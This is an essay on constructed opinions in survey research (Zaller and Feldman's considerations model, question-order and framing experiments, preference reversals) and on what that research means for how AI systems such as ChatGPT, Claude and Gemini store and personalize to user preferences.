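# Constructed opinions and what personalizing an AI system to a user targets

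## What personalization assumes about opinions

Personalizing an AI system means adapting its behaviour to one user. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer this as a standard feature. They record what a user likes, believes and is working on, and fit later answers to that record. But survey researchers and psychologists have found that many people have no ready-made opinion to report when asked. They put one together on the spot from whatever is on their minds, and their answer can change with the wording of the question or the day they are asked. These are called constructed opinions. If many opinions are like this, it is unclear what the target of personalization should be, meaning what about the user the system should match or serve.

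In May 1987, an interviewer for the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters, asked a teacher about the proper level of government services. The teacher emphatically wanted more services and spending, saying that the country faced an educational crisis and that any federal cut would shrink school funds that already fell short. When an interviewer asked the same question in June, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention the crisis in education. The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) paraphrase both answers in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*.

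The teacher showed no sign of being torn in either the May or the June interview. The conflict appears only when the two are compared, and this seems to be typical. Interviewers in the 1987 study also asked people to talk about each issue in their own words, and coders noted which side each remark favoured. Zaller and Feldman found that how one-sided a person's remarks were across both interviews helped predict whether the person's answer would stay the same. The same measure taken from a single interview predicted almost nothing.

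Over a gap of one month the teacher was in a minority. Going by the rates that Zaller and Feldman report, roughly three in four respondents gave the same answer on government services both times, where a coin toss between the two options would produce one in two. Longer gaps look worse. In 1980 the election studies interviewed the same people six months apart, and only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer on services or on relations with Russia, when chance alone would have produced about 30 per cent. (The two studies sorted answers into different categories, so the figures do not line up exactly.)

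Suppose the teacher had said both things to an AI assistant, and in July asks it to compare two candidates, one promising money for schools and the other a smaller government. The assistant's memory could contain only the June view, because it is more recent. It could contain both views with their dates, or a note that the teacher leans neither way. It could record that the teacher cares about schools and distrusts big government, which fits both conversations. Or it could contain nothing on the subject, and the assistant could ask. Each choice is defensible, and they would lead to rather different comparisons.

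### How assistants learn, store and act

A personalized assistant has to learn something about the user, store it, and act on it later. Developers have three main ways to do this, which differ in who does the learning and whether anyone can read what was learned.

Users can personalize a system by writing instructions for it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes custom instructions as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. The system keeps the text as the user wrote it and supplies it to the model along with new requests.

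A memory profile is a stored summary of a user that an assistant draws on in later conversations. Software selects what to keep, so a passing remark can end up in the profile even if the user never meant it as an instruction.

Preference fine-tuning changes the model itself. People rate its responses, or choose the better of two, and further training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. What the model learns is stored in its numerical parameters, where users cannot look it up or correct it. Fine-tuning a model for a single user is still mainly a research subject. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on personalizing language models, calls it computationally infeasible to fine-tune a separate model for each person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review from Stanford University, says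 such training needs a good deal of data from each user and can overfit to that user's habits. Training for commercial products mostly pools data from many users. For example, the ChatGPT setting that lets OpenAI train on chats and remembered information is labeled "Improve the model for everyone".

In 2026, companies have been rebuilding how their systems personalize through memory. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved items, which it wrote mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Dreaming* a new version of a background process that synthesizes a profile from many past conversations. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of the profile, correct it, or select "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references but leaves the original source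 in place. The summary does not list everything that ChatGPT may use.

Claude saves memory as separate topics during a conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google lets users add, edit and delete saved information for Gemini. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that in November the company began to roll out a summary of what Gemini remembers, with controls to correct or erase entries, officially for adults in the United States on a paid plan.

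Nearly all of the companies' examples are facts about a person's life or practical preferences that the person acts on every week. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", "Remember that I don't own a car" and "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher". OpenAI's examples include camera equipment, a trip to Singapore and a liking for quiet dinners. Someone who owns no car will say so in both May and June, however the question is asked. For the same reason, an assistant could safely store the fact that the 1987 respondent was a teacher. The respondent's view of government spending is less safe to store, because the answer may change with the month or the way the question is asked.

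By default, Claude does not store topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics, so it would keep neither of the teacher's statements. This default depends on how sensitive the information is rather than how stable it is. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, lists a gluten allergy under the same setting, though an allergy is about as stable as anything a user could mention. Many unstable judgements are not sensitive, such as whether a draft is too long or whether a new colleague is any good. Users can switch the default off, and Claude will then save political topics and show a notice each time.

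If the profile included politics, the system would have to reconcile the teacher's two statements. The technology news site Thurrott, covering the June update to ChatGPT, quoted an explanation that older saved memories went stale and "could also contradict one another". For most of what assistants store, the natural fix is to favor the newer statement. OpenAI gives the example of an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore, which the system changes to the past tense once the trip is over. Applying the same fix to the teacher's statements would record a change of mind that may not have happened.

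### The stability assumption

Technical papers on personalization sometimes state what the products leave implicit. POPI, a method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses two language models. One reads whatever signals a user has left, such as past conversations or a few choices between responses, and writes a short summary in ordinary language, z. The other takes a new prompt x and the summary and produces a response y = g(x, z). Training rewards a summary when it helps the second model distinguish the response the user preferred from the one they rejected.

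The summary has to work for prompts the user has not yet written, so Chen and colleagues assume that a user's core preferences are "relatively stable across interactions" and do not depend on the particular prompt. This assumption lets the system infer preferences once per user and reuse them everywhere, even when a different model does the writing. They grant that preferences evolve, but hold that in uses such as education and dialogue they stay consistent for long enough in practice. This is probably right for a user who likes short explanations with examples.

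Ziems and colleagues are less comfortable, and call deciding what the model should adapt to "a central challenge in personalization". Their example is a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that learns from this behaviour will give answers, while one that aims to help the student progress might offer hints. They also object that current approaches treat personalization as a static task, although people's needs change within a session and over years. They warn that even a system that had identified a user's current preferences perfectly might be following "moving targets". They add that the field lacks real-world benchmarks for personalization over time.

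That is a real problem, but the teacher's is different. If preferences are a moving target, the user has a definite preference at each moment and the system has to keep up with it. The teacher's mix of reasons may not have changed at all. Zaller and Feldman suggest that people can hold the same mix throughout and still give opposite answers with conviction, because different reasons come to mind on different days. Updating the profile more often would only make it follow these fluctuations more closely.

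### From response to target

We can distinguish these possibilities by writing r(q, c, t) for a person's response to question q in context c at time t. A response is what the person says, chooses or rates on one occasion. The question includes its wording and any answer options. The context is whatever surrounds the question, including what the interviewer or assistant said before, who is asking, and what the person has just read.

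In the teacher's case, q stayed the same and came near the end of the questionnaire both times. The date changed, and the parts of c that no researcher controls, such as the week's news or a bad day at school, may have changed too. The response changed from supporting more spending to supporting less.

If a person has a fixed opinion, their response r will stay much the same when the context c and time t vary, and when someone rewords the question q without changing what it asks. A summary that a system infers once and applies everywhere relies on this, since it treats the effects of context and time as noise. So does a memory entry such as "wants more money for education", which keeps the response but drops the question, context and date. ChatGPT can show which past chat contributed to an answer, so a user who follows the link may recover some of what the entry left out. Correcting an entry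 has the same problem, because a teacher who deletes the line about education in June is also responding to a particular question on a particular day.

The argument against taking such entries at face value runs as follows.

1. To personalize a system is to adapt it to what the user thinks or wants.
2. The system learns what the user thinks or wants from the user's responses.
3. People assemble many of their responses on the spot, partly from material that the question supplies.
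4. So a system that matches the response partly matches the question.

Premise 1 is a choice about the target, so no experiment could refute it. A designer might instead decide that a system should be faithful to what its user said. An assistant that followed the teacher's June answer would then have done its job, whatever had prompted that answer. Custom instructions come close to this, and few users would ask for more in matters such as the length or tone of replies. But the companies promise more. OpenAI's announcement uses the phrase "knowing you", which is a claim about the person that goes beyond any one remark.

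Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how these systems work, and the help pages largely support it. Files and emails are a partial exception because they aren't responses to the assistant's questions. But people still wrote them for a particular reader and occasion, and a blunt email to a landlord is poor evidence of how the sender likes to be spoken to.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is also empirical. Zaller and Feldman argue that survey respondents are, to a considerable extent, using the questionnaire to decide what their attitudes are. The standard question on services shows how that could happen. Its 1980 wording mentions people who would cut services, even those for health and schooling, to save public money. The question thus raises both schools and the size of the budget, and the teacher focused on one in May and the other in June. The wording was the same both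 times, so it cannot explain why the teacher's answer changed, but it may well have affected which two subjects were likely to come to mind.

How far this applies to AI assistants is open to dispute. A survey respondent quickly answers a series of questions on subjects a stranger chose. Someone talking to an assistant usually chooses the subject, often has a practical stake in it, and may have thought about it for weeks, which should make their responses steadier. On the other hand, an assistant that offers two drafts and asks which is better wrote both options, and its last few replies are part of the context for whatever the user says next. The premise is only about "many" opinions, so it may be true of views on public spending and false of diets. A system that stores both kinds of statement in the same format cannot tell them apart.

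The conclusion follows only if the system matches the user's response, and "partly" could mean a little or a lot. A designer can accept all three premises and still learn from what users say, as long as the system doesn't treat any single answer as the user's opinion. For example, an assistant that kept both of the teacher's answers, along with the questions that prompted them, would not be matching either answer.

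## How people assemble an answer from what comes to mind

If people make up many of their answers on the spot, they must draw on what Zaller and Feldman call considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other. Someone deciding whether to support more defence spending might think of waste at the Pentagon, and that consideration may well settle the answer. A month later, the same person might think of a cousin in the navy instead and answer differently.

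### Three axioms

Zaller and Feldman build their model on three axioms. The ambivalence axiom holds that "most people possess opposing considerations on most issues". They illustrate it with a study by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who interviewed 28 people at length about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work.

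According to the response axiom, people answer a question by averaging across whichever of these mixed considerations are salient, meaning at the front of their minds, when they are asked. By this axiom, Sartori would support the guarantee if two thoughts about undeserved wealth and one about welfare cheats occurred to him, but oppose it if he thought only of the cheats.

According to the accessibility axiom, which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently. In an experiment from the 1950s that Zaller and Feldman cite, Roman Catholics were more likely to agree with church doctrine, for instance on birth control, if something had just reminded them of their religion. The reminder could have had this effect by making an existing belief more likely to influence the answer, without changing any beliefs.

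The model allows for people whose considerations all favor the same side of an issue, as many political activists' do. These people will give the same answer whatever comes to mind. Zaller and Feldman think they are a minority on most issues.

### From question to answer

The axioms cover little of what happens between hearing a question and giving a reply. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide this process into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and maps the judgement onto the answer options.

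How people interpret a question can decide their answer before they start weighing considerations. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about an obscure bill before Congress, the Monetary Control Bill. When the question followed unrelated ones, 12.5 per cent were in favour. When it came straight after a block of questions on inflation, 27.5 per cent were, apparently because they took the bill for an anti-inflation measure, so the survey recorded their view on inflation as a view on the bill.

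The four steps overlap most with the axioms at retrieval, which Tourangeau and Rasinski also treat as a kind of sampling that over-represents whatever is most accessible. They add that a belief can be accessible because the person used it recently or often, or because something in the situation brings it up, and that most of these causes have little to do with how strongly the person holds it. So a person can base an answer on considerations they really hold, but not the ones that matter most to them.

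People combine the beliefs they retrieve by judging whether each one counts for or against the issue and how much it matters, which is trivial if only one has come to mind. They then turn the overall judgement into an answer. This step loses information, because a hesitant judgement and a firm one may both become "favour". People may also edit the answer at this point to match something they said earlier or to make a better impression.

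Tourangeau and Rasinski treat an attitude as a lasting structure in memory and the process of answering from it as the unreliable part. The psychologists Wilson and Hodges, in their chapter in *The Construction of Social Judgments*, instead call attitudes temporary constructions. As Zaller and Feldman summarize the idea, people make up an attitude as they respond, drawing on a large store of conflicting ideas. On this view, only the store of ideas lasts. *Attitude Construction*, a paper on evaluation in context, argues that psychologists can explain the main findings about attitudes without assuming any enduring disposition to like or dislike a thing. It also defends variability in people's evaluations, on the grounds that evaluation exists to guide action and should respond to the situation.

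These positions differ more on what to call an attitude than on what happens in an interview. According to each, beliefs, feelings or memories persist from one interview to the next, but a single answer doesn't directly measure them.

### An example with ten considerations

Under this model, people can often change their answers without changing their minds. Suppose a person has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against, all equally accessible, and answers from one drawn at random. They will say "for" 60 per cent of the time. If they are asked again and make a fresh draw, they repeat their answer when both draws are for (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both are against (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). They therefore give the same answer twice only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had tossed a coin. In general, if p is the chance of answering "for", the chance of giving the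 same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)².

If the person draws three considerations, with repeats allowed, and goes with the majority, the chance of answering "for" is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. The chance of giving the same answer on two occasions is about 54 per cent.

Suppose next that the wording of the question makes each of the four opposing considerations twice as accessible. They now count as eight, against six in favor, so a person who draws one consideration says "for" with probability 6/14, or 43 per cent. The more likely answer has changed from "for" to "against", although the person has learned no new argument.

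| Considerations drawn | Answers "for" | Gives the same answer twice | Answers "for" when the question favours the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 43% |
| 3 | 65% | 54% | 39% |
| 11 | 75% | 63% | 31% |

Drawing on more considerations makes answers steadier. Zaller and Feldman use this to explain why people who know a lot about politics, and so have more thoughts ready, give more consistent answers. But it doesn't correct for a slanted question. The last column gets worse with each row because a larger sample reflects the slanted odds more closely. Someone who thinks hard about a slanted question is therefore more likely to give the answer it favors than someone who answers off the top of their head.

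The calculation also shows that a repeat rate reveals little on its own. Roughly three in four people repeated their answer on government services in 1987. That would happen if everyone had an 85 to 15 mix of considerations and answered from one draw, or if half the public were entirely one-sided and the other half evenly split. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have to ask people what they were thinking.

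### The 1987 pilot study

This was the purpose of the National Election Studies pilot that produced the case of the vacillating teacher. In May 1987, interviewers telephoned 457 people who had taken part in the 1986 election study, and a month later they interviewed 360 of them again. Besides asking about government services, they asked whether the federal government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, and whether it should make special efforts to help black Americans.

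The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the interview and used the same version in both months. In the retrospective version, people answered the question and then said what had gone through their minds as they answered. In the stop-and-think version, the interviewer read the question but asked for people's thoughts before taking an answer. On services, for example, the interviewer asked what came to mind about fewer government services, then about more, and then read the original question again. Retrospective respondents made an average of 2.9 usable comments per issue, and stop-and-think respondents made 3.7. Coders sorted the comments by content into more than 140 categories.

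Zaller and Feldman describe two people whose answers about job guarantees did not show whether their thinking had changed. Respondent A opposed guarantees both times. In May, A called the idea un-American but also said that society has a duty to the needy. In June, A gave six reasons against guarantees and none in favour. Respondent C was torn in much the same way at both interviews, but switched from opposing guarantees to supporting them.

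Zaller and Feldman looked for three signs of ambivalence across the sample: remarks on opposing sides, statements that the question was difficult, such as "That's a tough question", and single comments that acknowledged both sides. Depending on the issue, 36 to 48 per cent of people in the retrospective version showed at least one sign over the two interviews. In the stop-and-think version, about 75 per cent did.

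Zaller and Feldman consider the lower figures too low, since people who have just answered will mostly mention the reasons for their answer. The higher figure could be too high, because the stop-and-think questions brought up each side in turn, and a cooperative person with a settled view might find something to say about both. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, their first report on these interviews, Zaller and Feldman (1987) admit that they cannot distinguish people who are deeply torn from people who "glibly mention several different ideas" because someone invited them to talk. The pilot is good evidence that many people can produce considerations on both sides, but weaker evidence about how many of them feel any pull from both.

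The balance of people's remarks correlated with their answers, at 0.67 to 0.83 in the retrospective version and 0.31 to 0.57 in the stop-and-think version. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the gap to mistakes in recording the answers, which seem to have been more common in the stop-and-think version. But in the 1987 report they also suggest that people who have just taken a side may look for reasons to justify it. The stop-and-think correlations are therefore more informative, because those people gave their thoughts before answering.

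If people simply averaged their considerations, everyone whose comments all favoured one side should repeat their answer, as should half of those whose comments were evenly balanced. The retrospective results came fairly close to this prediction. Among respondents whose comments in both months all favoured one side, 87 to 96 per cent repeated their answer, depending on the issue. Among those with evenly balanced comments, 50 to 59 per cent did, although this group never had more than 11 people. The stop-and-think results were further from the prediction, with 73 to 88 per cent of the one-sided group repeating their answer.

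Zaller and Feldman blame the shortfall mainly on coding. Two coders working on the same interview disagreed in 10 to 15 per cent of cases. About a tenth of remarks were too unclear to assign to a side. Two comments on the same side might be separate considerations or one idea expressed twice, and even someone listening to the call could not always tell which. Interviewers could not write down every word when a person talked for a minute or more. The 1987 report notes that errors like these make people's thinking look more changeable than it was, since the same idea in different words can be coded differently.

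### What stopping to think did

The stop-and-think version was also an experiment. If people's answers are unreliable because they consult only one or two considerations, making them consult more should make their answers more reliable, just as the repeat rate rises down the rows of the table. Zaller and Feldman tested this in two ways.

The first test measured how closely people's answers matched their general outlook on equality, individualism and the role of government. Stopping to think doubled the strength of this connection among the 40 per cent who knew most about politics. Among the 40 per cent who knew least, it did not strengthen the connection and may have weakened it.

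Zaller and Feldman then checked whether May's answers predicted June's. They compared the two versions on three issues at three levels of political knowledge. Contrary to their model's prediction, answers were less stable after stopping to think in eight of the nine comparisons. Among the least knowledgeable, the correlation between the two months' answers on job guarantees was 0.68 in the retrospective version and 0.45 in the stop-and-think version. The exception was aid to black Americans among the most knowledgeable, where the correlation was 0.70 in the retrospective version and 0.86 in the stop-and-think version. In a table of the model's predictions, Zaller and Feldman mark the prediction about stability "Not confirmed".

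A flaw in the questionnaire makes the failure hard to interpret. Only the retrospective version explicitly let people say they had no interest in the issue. Among the least knowledgeable, 38 per cent gave no opinion in that version, against 4 per cent in the other. The retrospective group therefore lost many of the people with the least to say, and would have looked steadier whatever effect thinking had. The flaw can't explain the improvement among knowledgeable people, which happened in spite of it, but it could explain much of the apparent harm to everyone else.

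In a series of experiments, Wilson and colleagues found that asking people to explain their attitudes made their reported attitudes worse at predicting their later behaviour, especially when they knew little about the subject. They argue that people asked for reasons think of ones that are easy to put into words, and that these crowd out feelings that would normally have influenced the answer. The sample of considerations becomes larger but less representative. If this is right, an assistant that asks a user to justify a preference before recording it could end up with a worse record, particularly if the subject is new to the user.

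### Keeping the verdict and forgetting the reasons

Other researchers hold that people often answer from a verdict they reached earlier rather than from reasons. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguish two kinds of judgement. People work out a memory-based judgement when asked, from whatever they can recall. They form an on-line judgement as the information arrives and retrieve it later. The distinction helps explain why, in laboratory studies, what people remember about a thing often has little relation to how they judge it.

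*An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation* (Lodge, McGraw and Stroh, 1989) applied the idea to politics. In this account, a voter keeps something like a running tally for each candidate. When the voter hears something new, they retrieve the tally, move it up or down, store the result and forget the details. This takes much less effort than remembering every fact until election day. It would also explain why people can say how much they liked a film or a politician but struggle to say why.

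In a test of this idea, 422 adults from Long Island, New York, read a brochure about a fictitious Republican congressman with 40 policy positions. About a quarter rated how easy each statement was to understand, which was meant to keep them from forming an opinion of him. The rest rated how much they liked each position and tried to form an overall impression as they read. After a five-minute vocabulary test, everyone evaluated the congressman and then took memory tests. Their reactions while reading predicted the final evaluation best, and the particular policies they could remember did not drive it. Memory was also biased, since people attributed to the congressman 48 per cent of the test policies they liked and 41 per cent of those they disliked.

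In *The Responsive Voter*, Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995) gave 356 adults a one-page fact sheet on two invented candidates and telephoned them between 1 and 31 days later, reaching 211. By then 54 per cent could not name any issue that either candidate had addressed, and most of the forgetting happened within a week. Yet most of those who had rated the candidates at the first session still knew which one they preferred. People's evaluations also reflected how they felt about the positions on the fact sheet, including ones they had forgotten. Once the researchers accounted for those feelings, the reasons people could recall explained nothing more about their evaluations.

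Conditions in both experiments favoured a running tally. In 1989 the researchers told most readers to form an impression, so the result shows what happens when people set out to judge, but not how often they do. In 1995 only half the participants rated the candidates at the first session, and they also answered at least 50 questions about them. Some may later have remembered what they had said rather than kept a tally all along. Still, preferences mostly survived drastic forgetting, which is hard to explain if people rebuild every judgement from the facts they can recall.

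### Telling the two accounts apart

The correlations between remarks and answers in the pilot study cannot show whether people build their answers from reasons or find reasons for answers they already have. If people build answers from reasons, their remarks should agree with their answers. But Lodge and colleagues point out that the remarks will agree just as well if someone retrieves a verdict and then searches memory for support when they have to explain it.

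One result in the 1987 report is better evidence, and it fits the rival theory more closely than Zaller and Feldman acknowledge. They tried to predict each June answer from the May answer and from the balance of the remarks people had made in May. If people average their considerations, the remarks should predict better, because they show how one-sided a person is, which a choice between two options does not. But the May answer was the stronger predictor in every comparison, and in the retrospective version the remarks added almost nothing in most comparisons. People's answers were also more stable from month to month than the reasons they gave.

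Zaller and Feldman took this to mean that one dominant consideration usually decides the answer and the others people mention have little effect. A stored verdict would also produce this pattern, because the answer would carry over from May to June while the supporting reasons varied with whatever people could think of that day. Another possibility is that coders made more errors with long spoken remarks than interviewers did with a choice between two options, and the pilot can't distinguish among these three explanations.

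Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure memory. The laboratory studies mostly ask people to recall the information they were given, while the pilot asked people for their own thoughts. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, compared the two methods and found that memory was related to judgement when people reported their own thoughts but not when they recalled the information. A person can forget what a candidate said about crime but remember thinking that the candidate sounded harsh. If judgements rest on thoughts like that, testing recall of facts will make judgement look more independent of memory than it is.

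A cleaner test is to change what comes to mind just before the question, without giving people any new information about the subject. Their answers should shift if they are assembling them rather than retrieving a finished verdict. Many political opinions look assembled by this test. In a Cold War experiment, Americans were twice as willing to let communist reporters into the country after answering a question about American reporters in Russia.

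Which process a person uses seems to depend mostly on their goal when they received the information. Lodge and colleagues argue that people who are trying to evaluate something update their judgment as they learn about it, while people who learn the same facts without that goal have to form a judgment from memory if someone later asks for one. *Individual and contextual variations in political candidate appraisal*, another experimental study, suggests that the way information about candidates is organized also affects which strategy voters can use, especially voters with little political knowledge.

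Zaller and Feldman accept that a full theory will need to include running evaluations. But they knew of no evidence for them in opinions about policies, as opposed to people, and did not expect to find much. Surveys cover too many issues, most of them too obscure, for anyone to have kept a running evaluation of each. Tourangeau and Rasinski's account can accommodate both theories at the retrieval step, where a person with a well-formed attitude may retrieve a general evaluation and everyone else retrieves a handful of beliefs.

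This division matters for personalization because much of what people tell an assistant concerns things they have been judging for some time, such as a colleague, a restaurant or a piece of software. A user who complains about a colleague probably remembers their opinion of the colleague but has forgotten many of the reasons for it. The opinion is likely to be the same next month, but the reasons they give today may be partly invented to fit it. When a user gives a first opinion on road pricing, their worries about traffic and the cost of driving may well last, but their answer could change the next time someone asks. An assistant that saved only the user's conclusions would do reasonably well with the colleague but badly with road pricing.

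## How wording, order and framing change answers

A user who makes up a view of road pricing on the spot may switch at random between favouring and opposing it from week to week. An assistant could handle this by asking several times, since random swings tend to cancel out. The problem is harder if the question pushes the user in a particular direction. Survey researchers call it a wording effect when a different phrasing changes people's responses, and an order effect when an earlier question does. A framing effect is a wording effect in which both phrasings describe the same facts, such as how many people a treatment saves or how many it fails to save.

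Asking again in the same way does not remove these effects. Suppose a person would support road pricing 50 per cent of the time when asked a neutral question, but 65 per cent of the time when the question mentions traffic jams. If an assistant asks the second question a hundred times, the average will settle near 65 per cent. Repetition averages out random variation but not the effect of the wording, so the assistant becomes more certain of a figure that depends on its own phrasing. Zaller and Feldman also distinguish these two problems, and note that wording and order influence all kinds of respondents, including well-informed ones.

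### Experiments on order and wording

The best-known order effect dates from 1948, when a survey asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send news home. Of those who got this question first, 37 per cent said yes. The figure was 73 per cent among those who were first asked whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that a norm of even-handedness leads people who have just claimed a right for their own side to grant it to the other.

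A 1947 poll on election spending shows the norm more clearly. When the question about businesses came first, 13 per cent of people would let businesses spend money on campaigns and 16 per cent would let labour unions do so. When the question about unions came first, the figures were 24 per cent for businesses and 23 per cent for unions. Support for the two groups was almost equal in either order, but it was higher when unions came first.

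Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated this experiment in ten countries. In the United States, 37 per cent would allow business spending and 38 per cent union spending when the business question came first, compared with 43 per cent for each when the union question came first. If even-handedness is the cause, order should matter only where people like one group better than the other. In the four samples where the two were about equally popular, order made no difference. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were more popular, support for union spending rose by about 5 points after the business question. The Icelandic results fitted less well, but the direction of the effect changed with people's sympathies, which is good evidence overall for the explanation.

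The reporters experiment has held up too, though the effect is now much smaller. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reran it in *Investigating variation in replicability*, which tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. They mostly used North Korea in place of the communist countries. The effect amounts to a gap of at most 15 percentage points, compared with 36 in the original. It was statistically significant in only 13 of the 36 samples, but Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people.

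Question order also affects answers about abortion. In 1979, 61 per cent of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When the survey asked first about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious birth defect, only 48 per cent said so. Stark and colleagues found that asking about the birth defect first lowered support in 13 of 14 samples, all except Japan's. The drop ranged from 3 points in Sweden to about 21 in Germany.

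Stark and colleagues also found that countries kept nearly the same ranking whichever question came first, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the two orders. A researcher comparing countries can therefore use either order, provided it is the same everywhere. This is less useful for an assistant, because it has to determine whether one particular user is for or against something, and no two users will have had the same conversation with it beforehand.

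Small changes of wording can matter as much as order. In a 1941 experiment by Donald Rugg, 62 per cent of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pools later experiments and confirms that people tend to answer "no" to questions about forbidding. Klein and colleagues also count the effect as replicated, but the effect size they report would require a gap of about 70 percentage points. They probably compared "yes" answers to the two questions, which mean opposite things, so their result is weak evidence about this effect.

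The survey researcher Tom Smith compared questions about "welfare" with questions about the poor. In every context he examined, "welfare" drew much more negative and less generous answers. The word also brought to mind waste and bureaucracy, while questions about the poor did so much less or not at all.

### Satisficing and the "don't know" option

Survey results change when questions let people decline to take a side. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of the field, reports that many more people say they have no opinion when a question offers that option than when they have to volunteer it. People are also less likely to give opinions on obscure or invented subjects when the option is offered. Similarly, in the 1987 pilot study, many more of the least knowledgeable people gave no opinion in the version that let them decline to take a side.

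In the studies that Krosnick reviews, offering a "no opinion" option does not make the remaining answers more stable when researchers repeat the question, as it should if the option removed only people who had nothing to report. When interviewers press people who chose "no opinion" to answer anyway, many express views that predict other things about them. Some had declined because they were torn or did not understand the question, and others because they thought only experts were entitled to an opinion.

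Krosnick suggests that many people who chose "no opinion" were satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. The option offers an easy way to stop thinking about the question. People satisfice more when a question is hard, when they find such thinking difficult, or when they have little reason to make the effort.

Satisficing would also explain why the order of the answer options matters. People who read a list tend to pick options near the top, because they stop at the first one that seems reasonable. People who hear a list read aloud more often pick one near the end, which is freshest in their minds. Satisficing may also be why people agree too readily. Across seven studies, 22 per cent of people on average agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 per cent disagreed with both. Krosnick thinks people look first for reasons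 to agree, and that some tire before they reach the reasons to disagree.

An assistant that asks "Shall I remember that you prefer formal emails?" invites the same shortcut. A "no preference" button would avoid forcing an answer, but some people with a preference would click it just because they didn't want to think about it.

### Choosing, pricing and framing

In the experiments described so far, people answered questions about issues. Psychologists have found similar effects when people choose between options, even ones as simple as two bets.

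Suppose one bet offers a 90 per cent chance of winning $10, and another a 10 per cent chance of winning $90. Each is worth $9 on average. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer bet when they have to pick one, but put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. This is called a preference reversal. A common explanation is that people focus more on the amount they could win when they name a price, and more on their chances of winning when they choose.

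The two responses contradict each other. Someone who prefers bet A to bet B, but considers A worth $8 and B worth $12, would pay $12 for B, swap it for A, and then sell A for $8. They would end up with no bet and $4 less, despite agreeing to every step. At least one of the responses must be a poor guide to what they want, but the contradiction does not show which.

Slovic drew a more radical conclusion in a 1995 paper on the construction of preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about human feedback to AI systems, summarizes it as the claim that people don't have a complete ranking of their options in advance, but construct a preference when they need one. Asking people for a price makes different considerations seem relevant than asking them to choose, so the procedure helps create the preference it is supposed to measure.

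Reversals alone cannot prove that people lack a definite ranking. A person might have one and be bad at putting prices on bets, in which case researchers should trust the choices. But defending that explanation requires a reason to trust choices over prices that does not itself come from a choice. Researchers can at least calculate the average winnings of a bet, but they have nothing similar to calculate when a user says which of two essays they like better.

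Framing effects arise even when the procedure stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people make different choices when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of the equivalent 10 per cent mortality rate. In a related problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, with 400 deaths under the first, most people prefer the gamble.

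Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment and another in which people reported how much television they watched, using a scale with either mostly low or mostly high options. People given the low scale were less likely to report more than two and a half hours a day, apparently because they took the middle of the scale to be normal. The table compares the original and later results in percentage points. Klein and colleagues give effect sizes in standardized units, so "up to" marks the largest percentage-point gap consistent with each effect size.

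| Effect | Original gap | Gap when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting communist reporters, after a question on American reporters | 36 | up to 15 |
| Allowing union spending, after a question on businesses (US) | 7 | 6 |
| Allowing abortion for a woman who wants no more children, after a question on birth defects (US) | 13 | 10 and 5.5 (two samples) |
| Choosing the certain programme, with lives saved instead of lives lost | up to 49 | up to 29 |
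| Reporting more than 2.5 hours of television, on a high instead of a low scale | up to 24 | up to 24 |

Some of the influences that psychologists have reported did not replicate. In earlier studies, photographs that happened to include an American flag made people's political answers more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire made people more supportive of the social system. Klein and colleagues repeated these studies and found neither effect. Two failures are limited evidence, but they suggest that people's opinions don't change with every cue. Most of the influences that did replicate were part of the question or brought up something relevant to it.

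### Which effects are mistakes

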